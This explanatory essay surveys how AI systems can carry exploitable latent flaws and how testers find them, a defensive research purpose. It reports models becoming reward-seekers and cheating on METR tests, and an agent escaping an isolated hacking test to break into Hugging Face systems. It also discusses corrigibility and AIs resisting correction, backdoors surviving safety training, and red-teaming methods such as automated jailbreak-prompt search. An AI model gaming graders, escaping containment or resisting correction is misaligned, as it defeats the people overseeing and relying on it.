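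To check the method, the researchers applied it to models deliberately trained to please one party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests it showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training rather than to the method. If the method is biased toward the grader, the measured level of reward-seeking is less certain than its upward trend.

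It is also unclear how general the trend is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 4, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning always produces reward-seeking.

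### Why varied training might make it worse

When a model has learned the wrong lesson, the usual remedy is to train it on more varied tasks. A model that learned to circle targets in a boat race might have learned to finish if it had also trained on courses without targets. But *Physics of RL*, an essay built around a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

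Suppose a developer can run 10,000 practice attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A skill that is useful for only one kind gets 1,000 attempts' worth of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader wants is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way, so more variety favors it over narrow skills. In the essay's model, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate after training, provided the training was diverse enough.

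The same reasoning applies to any habit that helps everywhere, including reading the instructions carefully and doing what they ask. Variety alone therefore doesn't determine whether a model ends up following its developers' intentions or its grader's preferences. That depends on how often the two conflict during training and which one is rewarded when they do. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. Researchers could use such measurements to test arguments like these, which are still mostly qualitative.

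### The break-in at Hugging Face

A test also relies on whatever keeps the tested system inside it. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in July 2026 an agent running on several OpenAI models escaped a cybersecurity test that was supposed to be isolated. The agent exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

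OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had relaxed some of their usual restrictions for the test. The incident is therefore weak evidence about how the models would behave in ordinary use, and Brinsa stresses that they had not developed a political agenda. It is stronger evidence about the isolation, which failed against a system that could find new flaws.

### Safe because the model is weak

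METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has also caught models exploiting its tests. Højmark and colleagues cite METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that helped find the flaws in PHP. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

In 2022, Gao and colleagues could leave deliberate manipulation out of their measurements because their models were too weak for it. An exploitable helper may likewise do little harm only because the model being trained is not yet a capable adversary. PHP's maintainers similarly tolerated a known memory defect because nobody knew how to exploit it. Such judgments may no longer hold once a more capable model arrives.

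## Can a capable AI reason in ways that an adversary can exploit?

Latent flaws can also lie in how an agent weighs its choices, and the simplest example is a circular preference. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap its apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. Each swap gives the agent something it prefers, but it ends up with an apple again and three fewer pennies, and the trader can start over. Philosophers call this series of offers a money pump. Nobody would notice the problem in an agent that only ever chose between apples and bananas.

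A plausible calculation can have the same effect. Casper, whose definition of an Achilles heel resembles that of a latent flaw, describes two sealed envelopes that each hold at least $8, one with twice as much as the other. An agent picks one and may pay $1 to switch. If its envelope holds X, the agent reasons, the other is equally likely to hold 2X or X/2, which averages

½(2X) + ½(X/2) = 1.25X.

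Switching therefore seems to gain at least $2, so the agent pays to switch. The same argument applies to the new envelope, so the agent pays to switch back, and so on without end. The agent's mistake is to assume that the other envelope is equally likely to hold twice X or half X, whatever X is. Suppose the envelopes are equally likely to hold $8 and $16 or $16 and $32. An agent that holds $32 always loses $16 by switching, and averaged over all cases, this loss cancels the gain from switching when it holds $8 or $16.

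### Newcomb's problem

Both of those agents make a clear mistake, but decision theorists have also devised offers that exploit agents who follow either of the two leading theories of rational choice. These theories lead to different choices in a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone, or take both it and a transparent box containing $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1 million in the closed box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the agent to take both.

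Let K be a state of affairs that the choice cannot affect, such as the million being in the box, and let u(K, a) be the value of choosing a in that state. Evidential decision theory scores a choice by

Σ P(K | a) u(K, a),

which uses the probability of K given that the agent makes that choice. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so it scores $990,000, while taking both scores $11,000. Causal decision theory replaces P(K | a) with P(K), because the choice cannot change what is already in the box. Taking both is then worth $1,000 more, whatever the box contains.

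The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz defends taking both boxes, although he accepts that most people who take both leave with $1,000 and most who take only one leave with a million. Whether or not he is right, Newcomb's problem is of little use to an adversary, because no player has to lose money. The two theories also agree on most everyday decisions, so an agent's behavior under ordinary conditions would seldom show which one it follows.

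### Selling boxes to a causal agent

An adversary can do better with an offer from Casper's survey. A predictor puts −$1, a debt, in whichever of two boxes it expects the agent to take, and $3 in the other. If the agent thinks that the predictor expected box A with probability p, a causal agent values the boxes at

A: −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p

B: 3 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1.

The two values always add up to $2, so at least one box looks worth $1 or more. The agent takes that box and loses $1 every round against a perfect predictor. The sum stays the same even if experience changes p, so the agent keeps playing. Against a predictor with accuracy q, the agent gets an average of 3 − 4q dollars per round, which is a loss whenever q is above 75%.

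The trap works only if the agent decides to play and picks a box in a single step. A causal agent that must decide in advance whether to play treats its later pick as a fact about the world that the predictor will probably have foreseen, so it expects to lose and declines to play.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who profits by predicting the choices of a buyer who follows causal decision theory. The seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. She has put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. A box he buys holds the money only a quarter of the time, so he loses 25 cents on average. But he knows that at least one of the two boxes holds $3, so he must consider at least one of them at least 50% likely to hold it. He expects a profit of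 50 cents or more from that box, so he buys.

Suppose the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and sells the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday and, judging that choice as an outside observer would, expects to lose 25 cents. He therefore pays the 20 cents, a certain loss that he could have avoided by refusing both offers. *Frustration and Delay* describes a related case, in which a causal agent turns down a free $1,000 and ends up $1,000 poorer as a result.

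### Can the buyer escape?

One defense is to be unpredictable, but the seller only needs to predict slightly better than chance. If she is right 55% of the time about which box the buyer will take, and puts $2.10 in the other one, at least one box will seem to the buyer to be worth $1.05 or more, but the box he picks is worth 94.5 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. A computer program that always gives the same answer to the same input is easier still to predict, because anyone with a copy can run it in advance.

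A buyer who flips a coin may do better. Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, prefers a version of causal decision theory in which the buyer stays undecided between the boxes. If the seller has filled one box and cannot foresee how the indecision will end, the buyer finds the $3 half the time, for an average profit of 50 cents. An evidential agent would decline to buy and get nothing. However, a seller who can see that the buyer is about to flip a coin can empty both boxes. If the seller can foresee how the indecision will end, Schwarz finds that no choice is stable, and he is inclined to accept that rationality may not determine what to do in such a case. The idea that buying a box is right does not appeal to him.

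Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest another repair, in which the buyer considers several plausible sets of probabilities and judges each box by whichever set is least favorable to it. For each box, at least one set implies that it is probably empty, so the buyer declines both. This buyer would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The repair conflicts with a principle, which some philosophers accept, that a rational agent should always take at least one of two complementary bets.

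*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends causal decision theory by arguing that a nearly perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem would have to simulate the person's thoughts. People facing the boxes then couldn't tell whether they were the person or the simulation. Since a simulated choice affects what goes into the box, causal decision theory itself favors taking one box. This argument does not help against a seller who is right only 55% or 75% of the time, and Neal thinks that moderately accurate predictors could work from ordinary statistical patterns. His predictor has an easier job than the seller, though, because people in Newcomb's problem have no reason to hide what they will do.

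An adversary may be able to copy an AI and run the copy to predict what the AI will do. Unpredictability is therefore a weak protection for an AI unless it has a source of randomness that the adversary cannot see.

### Paying for good news

Evidential decision theory avoids the seller's trap but has another weakness. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe a homeowner who has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1 million. An honest and perfectly accurate predictor finds out whether the rumor is true. It then sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these statements is true: the house has termites, or she will pay. This condition is an "exclusive or" (XOR), so the puzzle is called XOR blackmail.

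| | House has termites | House has no termites |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| Owner who would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

Once the letter has arrived, paying means that the house has no termites and refusing means that it does. An evidential agent therefore pays, but paying doesn't affect the termites, only when the letter comes. If 1% of houses have termites, owners who would pay lose $10,990 on average, compared with $10,000 for owners who would refuse. A causal agent refuses because the house either has termites already or doesn't.

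*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) gives an earlier version in which the victim is an AI that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who has read the AI's source code extracts large sums from it by sending a similar message about a possible scandal.

Critics of evidential decision theory often imagine a lesion that causes both cancer and a love of smoking, in a world where smoking is harmless. An evidential agent seems bound to avoid smoking, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. Evidential theorists have two standard defenses against such examples. According to the "tickle defense", the agent already feels the urge to smoke, and that urge is evidence of the lesion, so smoking adds no further evidence. The other defense, ratification, lets an agent choose only what it would still choose after learning its own choice.

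Yudkowsky and Soares argue that neither defense works against the letter. However well the homeowner knows her own mind, she cannot both pay and have termites once she has received the letter. If she learns that she is going to pay, she still prefers to pay. Among people who receive the letter, those who pay never have termites, as an evidentialist could point out, but this is only because the predictor doesn't send the letter to payers who have termites.

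Because a perfect predictor may seem too strange to worry about, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) constructed a case without one in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*. Captors toss a coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. He sees a warning light in each of two rounds, and his memory of each round is erased. The light has a 90% chance of being red if he will be tortured and a 10% chance if he will be freed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make any later light red too, and he knows that he will always make the same choice.

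If John never pays, a red light means a 90% chance of torture, but if he does pay, his estimate is between 50% and 90%. So an evidential agent pays, even though the coin has already landed.

The estimate falls because John can see either of two sequences if he pays. Two reds imply a 90% chance of torture, since the second red adds no information. A green followed by a red leaves the chance at 50%, since the two cancel out. The argument depends on a disputed view of how people should reason when they don't know which round they are in, and Isaacs and Levinstein show that on a rival view paying doesn't lower the estimate.

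Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, points out that for almost any two decision theories, someone can invent a case in which the first does better and another in which the second does. Losing in an invented case is therefore weak evidence that a theory is wrong. Such losses matter more when an adversary can learn which theory its target follows and then pick a case in which that theory does badly.

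### Who gets threatened?

In *Termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR blackmail" because the predictor did not plant the termites and threatens nobody. Someone making a real threat exploits a different habit, that of deciding what to do only after the threat has arrived.

The forum post *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives the example of an extortionist who can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. The company would lose far more by refusing, so a causal agent pays. But the attack also costs the extortionist something, so a careful extortionist first predicts which companies would pay and attacks only those.

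Until an extortionist appears, the two kinds of company have identical accounts, because a willingness to pay costs nothing when nobody demands payment. If an attack costs the extortionist $30 and a successful one brings in $100, it is worthwhile when the company is more than 30% likely to pay. This is the earlier condition p × G > C, applied to the victim's willingness to pay instead of a software flaw.

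Refusing to pay costs the company money when the extortionist wrongly predicts that it will pay. If lost data would cost the company $10,000, always refusing beats paying $100 every time only if fewer than 1% of attempts hit a refuser by mistake. The post assumes one error in a trillion trillion, which no real criminal could match. It also distinguishes whether a policy is rational from whether following it is rational once the data are gone, two questions that people often confuse.

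Yudkowsky and Soares advocate functional decision theory, which has an agent judge its policy. The agent chooses the answer its decision procedure should give, counting the effects on anyone who predicts that procedure. Such an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and ignores the termite letter. Critics reply that nobody has said precisely when two systems run the same procedure. Casper adds that no decision theory can succeed in every situation, since a powerful enough opponent could punish whoever follows it.

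Greater intelligence on both sides may not end conflicts between them. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns that advanced AIs could disagree about which of several good outcomes to aim for, and race to commit first.

### Casper's hypothesis

Casper hypothesizes that a highly successful agent, even a superintelligent one, can have stable flaws of this kind. The hypothesis would be false if developers could rarely or never build a capable system with such flaws. It concerns only what is possible and gives no estimate of how common these flaws are.

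His survey also includes beliefs about probability. In one puzzle, researchers put Sleeping Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget the first waking. Some philosophers, called halfers, hold that on waking she should still think heads 50% likely. A bookmaker can exploit a halfer who follows causal decision theory with two bets, the second of which he offers at every waking:

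| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on Sunday | −$13 | +$16 |
| Bet at each waking | +$11 | −$9 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

Both bets look favorable to her when she accepts them. She loses $2 either way, because tails makes her take the second bet twice.

Casper also explains how training might produce an evidential or a causal agent. A system that learns only from what actually happened would learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem, because that pays better. One that also learns from imagined alternatives would learn to take both, because doing so would always have earned it $1,000 more. Neither lesson would much affect the system's behavior in other situations.

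The least certain part of the hypothesis is that the flaws would last. Casper concedes that a system may correct a weakness once it learns about it, perhaps by reading his paper, and that most such flaws would not automatically carry over to a successor the system designed. For example, an agent that uses causal decision theory and expects to face Newcomb's problem would rewrite itself beforehand to take one box.

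People might also use these flaws to contain a dangerous AI. In the discussion of *Pitfalls for AI Systems via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, Casper's plain-language summary, one reader proposed secret "philosophical landmines" that would stop an AI. Another replied that the AI worth worrying about is one that such puzzles wouldn't stop. Casper also objects that a powerful AI could take the million dollars without playing the game, and that an ordinary bribe might work just as well.

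### Is willingness to be corrected a flaw?

The most debatable entry in Casper's survey is corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people switch it off or change its goals. Researchers usually want this property, but Casper includes it because an AI that accepts a correction is normally acting against its current goals.

One list gives five requirements for a corrigible system with a correction switch. The system must obey the switch, must not try to prevent anyone from pressing it, must not try to get it pressed, must not do either through other agents, and must otherwise work normally. These requirements are a safeguard for the designers, but the second makes no exception for a thief. An AI that is indifferent to the switch has no reason of its own to guard it, and whoever captures the switch gains the same control the designers had.

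Whether corrigibility is a latent flaw depends on whose goals are used to judge the harm. Every correction is a loss by the AI's current goals, but by its designers' goals, corrigibility does harm only when the wrong person can correct the AI, which fits the definition of a latent flaw. The remedy is then to restrict who can make corrections, since an AI that resisted everyone would also stop its designers from correcting it. Casper notes one form of corrigibility that does not fit his definition: an AI that is unsure of its true goals, and tries to learn them from people, may welcome a correction as useful information.

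### An early trial on GPT-4

The informal 2023 trial *GPT-4 is easily controlled/exploited with tricky decision theoretic dilemmas* tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on the puzzles in Casper's survey. GPT-4 said it would pay in XOR blackmail, took the halfer position on a version of Sleeping Beauty, and accepted the faulty argument about the two envelopes. It also said it would accept correction.

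The trial is weak evidence even about GPT-4. The tester needed a handful of attempts to get a wrong answer to Newcomb's problem. In a version with transparent boxes, the model answered correctly twice before it gave a wrong answer. The post does not count successes and failures, so readers can't tell a stable flaw from an occasional mistake. Some answers were plain errors, such as 24 divided by 100 equals 6, and on the hardest logical puzzles GPT-4 failed to follow the reasoning at all. The "correct" answers are also partly a matter of opinion, since causal and evidential decision theorists would each take both transparent boxes.

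When a reader asked how the tester knew that GPT-4 had fallen for a dilemma, the tester admitted relying on what the model said. Another reader suggested putting the model in concrete situations where its words would count as actions. The bargaining experiments in which GPT-5.2 accepted roughly 10 out of 100 did this, and they are better evidence about exploitable choices, although they did not test for any particular decision theory. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and its answers don't show what current models would do.

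### Will capable systems shed these patterns?

Stephen Omohundro and Eliezer Yudkowsky inspired an argument that capable AI will lose its exploitable habits. Developers and markets favor competent systems, and a system that anyone can drain of money is not competent. On this argument, an agent can avoid all such money pumps only by acting as if it maximized expected utility (the value of each outcome weighted by its probability), so sufficiently advanced AI should act this way.

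Bales finds a gap at each step of the argument. The mathematics requires four properties of an agent's preferences, and philosophers have money pumps for violations of only three. The fourth, continuity, implies that an agent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. An agent without it might pay a penny to avoid the risk whether it is 10% or one in a billion. That seems odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny and suffers no guaranteed loss.

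Nor would competition necessarily remove every pattern that an adversary could exploit. Suppose that three company directors rank options X, Y and Z as follows:

- Alice: X, Y, Z
- Bob: Y, Z, X
- Carol: Z, X, Y

Under majority voting, a group can prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, the same cycle as in the fruit example. Many company boards vote this way despite fierce competition, so Bales infers that the danger of exploitation is small in practice or that the benefits of voting outweigh it. Protecting an AI from money pumps also does nothing against fraud or threats, and the effort might do more good elsewhere, for example in teaching the AI about financial markets.

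Finally, the conclusion predicts very little. The agent with the fruit might want a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two, in which case its three pennies bought what it wanted. Any behavior maximizes expected utility for some set of wants, so describing an AI that way is informative only if one already knows something about what it wants.

Bales expects something weaker, that pressure will push AI toward fewer exploitable patterns, especially in situations that it meets often and where exploitation is a serious risk. That might cover most dealings with people, but it leaves out rare situations that no one has yet exploited, which is where latent flaws are by definition. KataGo's developers had good reason to want a program that no opponent could exploit, but self-play still left it vulnerable to the ring attack.

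Oesterheld and Conitzer's seller could exploit even an AI that maximized expected utility perfectly, because causal decision theory is one way of maximizing expected utility. Bales sets aside the dispute between causal and evidential theories, but he mentions that AI may be more vulnerable than people in one way, because an adversary might obtain its source code.

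## How can such flaws be found before strong adversaries exist?

A developer wants to know what an adversary could do to a system two years from now, but that adversary may be more skilled than anyone the developer could hire today. Researchers have tried to get around this by training opponents against a system, giving present-day attackers unfair advantages, and measuring how attacks improve as attackers become more capable. They have also searched for contradictions in a system's answers and, for very small systems, proved that a type of flaw is absent.

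### Training an opponent and choosing where the game starts

The most direct method is to freeze the system, train an opponent against it, and measure the opponent's gain. Researchers used this method to find KataGo's weakness with rings and, in the profit-driven search, to test bargaining agents. But those opponents started each game at the beginning, so they had to learn both how to reach a situation that the target misjudged and how to exploit it.

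A tester can skip the first part by searching over situations too. Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, did this with a method they call MADRID. Their target was TiZero, a program that plays simulated 11-a-side football. It had trained for 45 days on a large network of computers and was far better than earlier programs. The search works as follows:

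1. Divide the field into 160 cells according to the position of the ball, and collect 51 reference players: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple bots that come with the game.
2. Place the footballers and the ball at random, and let a reference player control one team against TiZero for a short time.
3. Put TiZero in charge of that team too, from the same starting positions, and compare the results.
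4. Move the footballers and the ball slightly and try again. Keep the new situation if TiZero falls further behind the reference player than in the best situation found so far for that cell and player.

Let V(a, b) be 1 if a scores, −1 if b scores and 0 if nobody does. For target T and reference player r, the search looks for situations with a high value of

V(r, T) − V(T, T).

Comparing TiZero with reference players gives an estimate of its regret, which is how much better it could have done. On random situations the estimate was slightly negative, because TiZero was better than the reference players. In about 90% of the situations that the search produced, a supposedly weaker player did better than TiZero. TiZero passed to teammates who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an opponent could walk past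 three of them with the ball and score.

The estimate is only a lower bound on the true regret. A value of zero would mean that none of the 51 reference players did better, and 48 of those were earlier versions of the same program, which may share its blind spots. Some high values may also be luck, since the search keeps the highest estimates and each comes from only four short games. And a tester may set up a situation by hand that no opponent could bring about in a real match.

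The same kind of search works on text. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes a version that collects many different prompts that make a language model misbehave, and reports that it was used to test Meta's Llama 3 models.

### Giving today's attacker an unfair advantage

A tester can also make up for an attacker's lack of skill by providing help that a real attacker would not have. KataGo's adversary, for example, could look up KataGo's evaluation of any position.

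In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) measured how much looking inside a model helps in finding its flaws. They used a model that predicts whether a legal case involves a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. In each of 500 cases, they reworded one fact without changing its meaning. When they picked the fact at random, the verdict rarely changed, and only when the model had been close to undecided. When they instead looked inside the model to find the fact it gave the most weight and reworded that one, half of the "no violation" verdicts and 7% of the "violation" verdicts were reversed.

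Testers can use extra computing power to run a better search. Fluri and colleagues also looked for pairs of equivalent chess positions that a strong program rated differently. A search that built on its earlier finds turned up severe disagreements in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. It found fewer mild ones, about 9% compared with 15%, so a tester who counted disagreements of every size would have rated it below random sampling.

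Extra attempts are the easiest advantage to provide and the easiest to misjudge. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10% for half of an attacker's goals and 0.1% for the other half. Putting the average, about 5%, into the formula 1 − (1 − p)^25 predicts that 25 attempts at each goal will achieve 73% of the goals. The correct figure is 48%, because the attempts achieve nearly all the easy goals but very few of the hard ones. A tester therefore needs to estimate p for each goal separately.

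None of these advantages gives the tester new ideas. A tester who assumed that an intruder has no account on the network could have missed Lowe's attack even with unlimited computing power. No one knows how many years of progress each advantage equals, either. A developer could estimate this roughly by giving last year's attacker the advantage and checking whether it finds the flaws in an old system that this year's attacker finds without it.

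### Measuring how attacks improve with ability

If attackers of different strengths already exist, a tester can measure how success changes with strength and extend the trend to stronger attackers. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairings of language models, in which one model tried to persuade the other to answer harmful requests. Each attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 requests. The researchers had first removed the attackers' safety training so that the attackers would not refuse.

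They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. They converted each score s, and each success rate, to

logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)),

which is zero at 50% and has no upper or lower limit. With the gap δ as the attacker's converted score minus the target's, success followed

logit(success rate) = kδ + b.

The typical values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human tester would score 89.8% on the exam. For such a tester, the formula gives the following:

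| Target's exam score | Gap δ | Predicted success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | +1.69 | 89% |
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 99% | −2.42 | 0.7% |

A company that relies on the same human testers year after year should therefore expect them to find fewer and fewer flaws. The decline may reflect the testers' abilities more than the number of flaws that remain. Attacks on a model already in use, however, succeed more often as attackers become more capable. Against a model that scores 80%, an attacker with the same score succeeds 31% of the time, and one that scores 95% succeeds 87% of the time.

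A curve based on one family of open models also predicted the results against newer commercial models well. But four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than expected from their exam scores. At least one of them had probably been trained on similar attacks, and some of the others were known to refuse even harmless requests. Panfilov and colleagues also warn that an attacker trained specifically for the task might do far better than expected from its exam score.

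Bargaining experiments can measure the gap in ability between AI agents in money. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents negotiate prices for real products such as cars and phones. Compared with negotiations between two copies of a strong model, buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less. Within one family of models, larger versions got better deals in both roles.

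This trend does not hold between companies. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. When the best models of different companies met, Alibaba's was the weakest seller and kept only 27% of the available gains. That model was highly capable, so a forecast based on ability alone would not have predicted this result.

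Liang and Xu also counted contracts that lost money for one side. The weakest group of models accepted such a contract in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle group in 0.6% and the best group in none. These results don't show that the problem disappears as models improve, because nobody in the experiment was searching for messages that would make a model accept a loss. GPT-5.2, one of their stronger models, lost money on average against the profit-driven search.

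Trends in small models can also be a misleading guide to large ones. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) studies how the effort needed to keep a type of failure below a fixed limit grows with model size N. In public data on one family of text classifiers, the computing power needed to bring attack success under 10% grew as N^0.60, so a model ten times as large needed about four times as much. The effort grows at different rates for other types of failure, and Canale proves that adding these efforts together makes small models misleading.

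Suppose one type of failure takes 100 × N^0.5 units of effort and another takes N^1.2. Together they take 101 units at N = 1 and 332 at N = 10. Extending a straight line through those two points on a logarithmic chart gives about 11,800 units at N = 10,000. The true figure is about 73,100, because the second type, which adds little to the total in small models, makes up most of it in large ones.

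Canale's experiment with a planted backdoor shows that a trend can miss a flaw entirely. Safety training that did not include the trigger left the backdoor in place in four of five model sizes, although 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove it when the training included the trigger.

### Looking for contradictions

All these methods need a way to recognize a failure, which is difficult if the system is better at the task than its testers. Fluri and colleagues look for contradictions between a model's answers, which can reveal an error even when nobody knows which answer is right. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

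To use the method, a tester writes down a rule that connects the right answers to several questions, asks the system each question separately, and checks whether its answers break the rule. Fluri and colleagues tried it on Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates positions from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. A position without pawns should keep its rating when the board is rotated, and so should any position when the players swap colors and pieces. The rating should also stay about the same after the only legal move or the best one.

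| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Rating moved by more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns | 200,000 | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Playing Leela's own recommended move | 400,000 | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the players' positions | 400,000 | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move. After that move, Leela put Black's chance at zero. Eight times as much search reduced the number of such failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If that trend continued, a thousandfold reduction would take about 2,000 to 480,000 times as much search.

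Language models did much worse when Fluri and colleagues asked them for forecasts. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite added up to more than 20 points above or below 100% in 10.9% of cases. On a harder test, which compared the probability of A given B with that of B given A, 58.8% of cases were badly inconsistent. Telling GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite reduced the first figure to 2.9%, but the second did not improve, and answers to reworded questions became slightly less consistent. This is weak evidence that fixing one kind of contradiction does not fix others.

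An adversary can profit from some contradictions. Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite, and will trade at those prices. A trader can sell the forecaster two bets, one for $0.60 that pays $1 if the event happens and one for $0.50 that pays $1 if it does not. The trader collects $1.10 and pays out $1 whatever happens, gaining $0.10 on each pair of bets. Gamblers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

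Less obvious contradictions take more bets. Say a forecaster gives a 0.5 chance of rain, a 0.6 chance that a match is canceled if it rains, and a 0.4 chance of both rain and cancellation. The last figure should be 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. A trader can profit as follows:

| Trader's bet | Rain, canceled | Rain, played | No rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "canceled if it rains" for $0.60, refunded if it stays dry | +$0.40 | −$0.60 | $0 |
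| Sell "rain and canceled" for $0.40 | −$0.60 | +$0.40 | +$0.40 |
| Buy 0.6 of a $1 bet on rain for $0.30 | +$0.30 | +$0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Total | +$0.10 | +$0.10 | +$0.10 |

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) derives a general formula for the guaranteed gain from three forecasts of this kind, using a scoring rule instead of bets at fixed prices.

A computer can search through all possible combinations of bets at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a share's return on the next day would fall in various ranges. Let p_i be the model's probability for event i, let M_ij be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not, and let b_i be the trader's stake on event i, with a minus sign for a sale. The largest guaranteed profit is

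max_b min_j Σ b_i (M_ij − p_i),

where the stakes add up to at most 1, ignoring signs. By this measure the earlier pair of forecasts is worth 0.05, because the trader has to divide one unit between two bets.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did best, with an average guaranteed profit of 0.002, and Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with 0.199. The models' results on this test differed by a factor of about 100, although their accuracy was nearly the same. GPT-OSS-120B also became less consistent when the questioner added irrelevant remarks, such as having had coffee or having a phone battery at 70%. The contradictions almost vanished when the model saw all 14 questions at once, but an adversary has no reason to ask them together.

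The method doesn't require known outcomes, so Andrews and Sarkar could test forecasts of events ten years away. But consistent answers can all be wrong. For example, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow is perfectly consistent. GPT-OSS-120B had the most consistent forecasts of the 15 models, yet it lost more than any other target in the profit-driven search's test of ultimatum bargaining.

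### Proving that a flaw is absent

Testing can miss a flaw however long it continues, whereas a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws. Lowe, in *Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR*, did this for the identification method that his own attack had broken. He used a model checker, a program that works through everything a small system can do:

1. Describe Alice and Bob as simple programs. Alice can start one conversation and Bob can answer one, and each has one random number.
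2. Describe an intruder who has an account of his own. He can intercept any message, decrypt whatever someone has encrypted for him, replay messages he cannot read, and build new ones from what he knows.
3. State the goal, for instance that Bob never completes a conversation with Alice unless Alice started one with him.
4. Let the computer explore every possible sequence of events and report any that violates the goal.

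The computer checked the original method and printed the attack in which Charlie passes messages between Alice and Bob. After Lowe added Bob's name to Bob's reply, the computer found no violation. Such checks typically took less than two minutes.

A real network has more than two honest users, and they hold many conversations at once. Lowe therefore proved by hand that any successful attack on a network of any size would also work on the small system. Suppose an intruder in a large network tries to impersonate Alice to Bob. Bob sends {N_A, N_B, Bob}K_A, and the intruder has to send back N_B. The intruder cannot read the message, so he needs Alice to decrypt it. Because the message contains Bob's name, Alice will do so only as part of a conversation with Bob. In that case she really did start a conversation with Bob, and nobody has impersonated her.

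The other users contributed nothing to this attempt. Lowe shows the same for an intruder who poses as Bob to fool Alice, and also shows that several intruders with many accounts can do no more than a single intruder. Since the computer had already checked the small system completely, the repaired method is secure in a system of any size.

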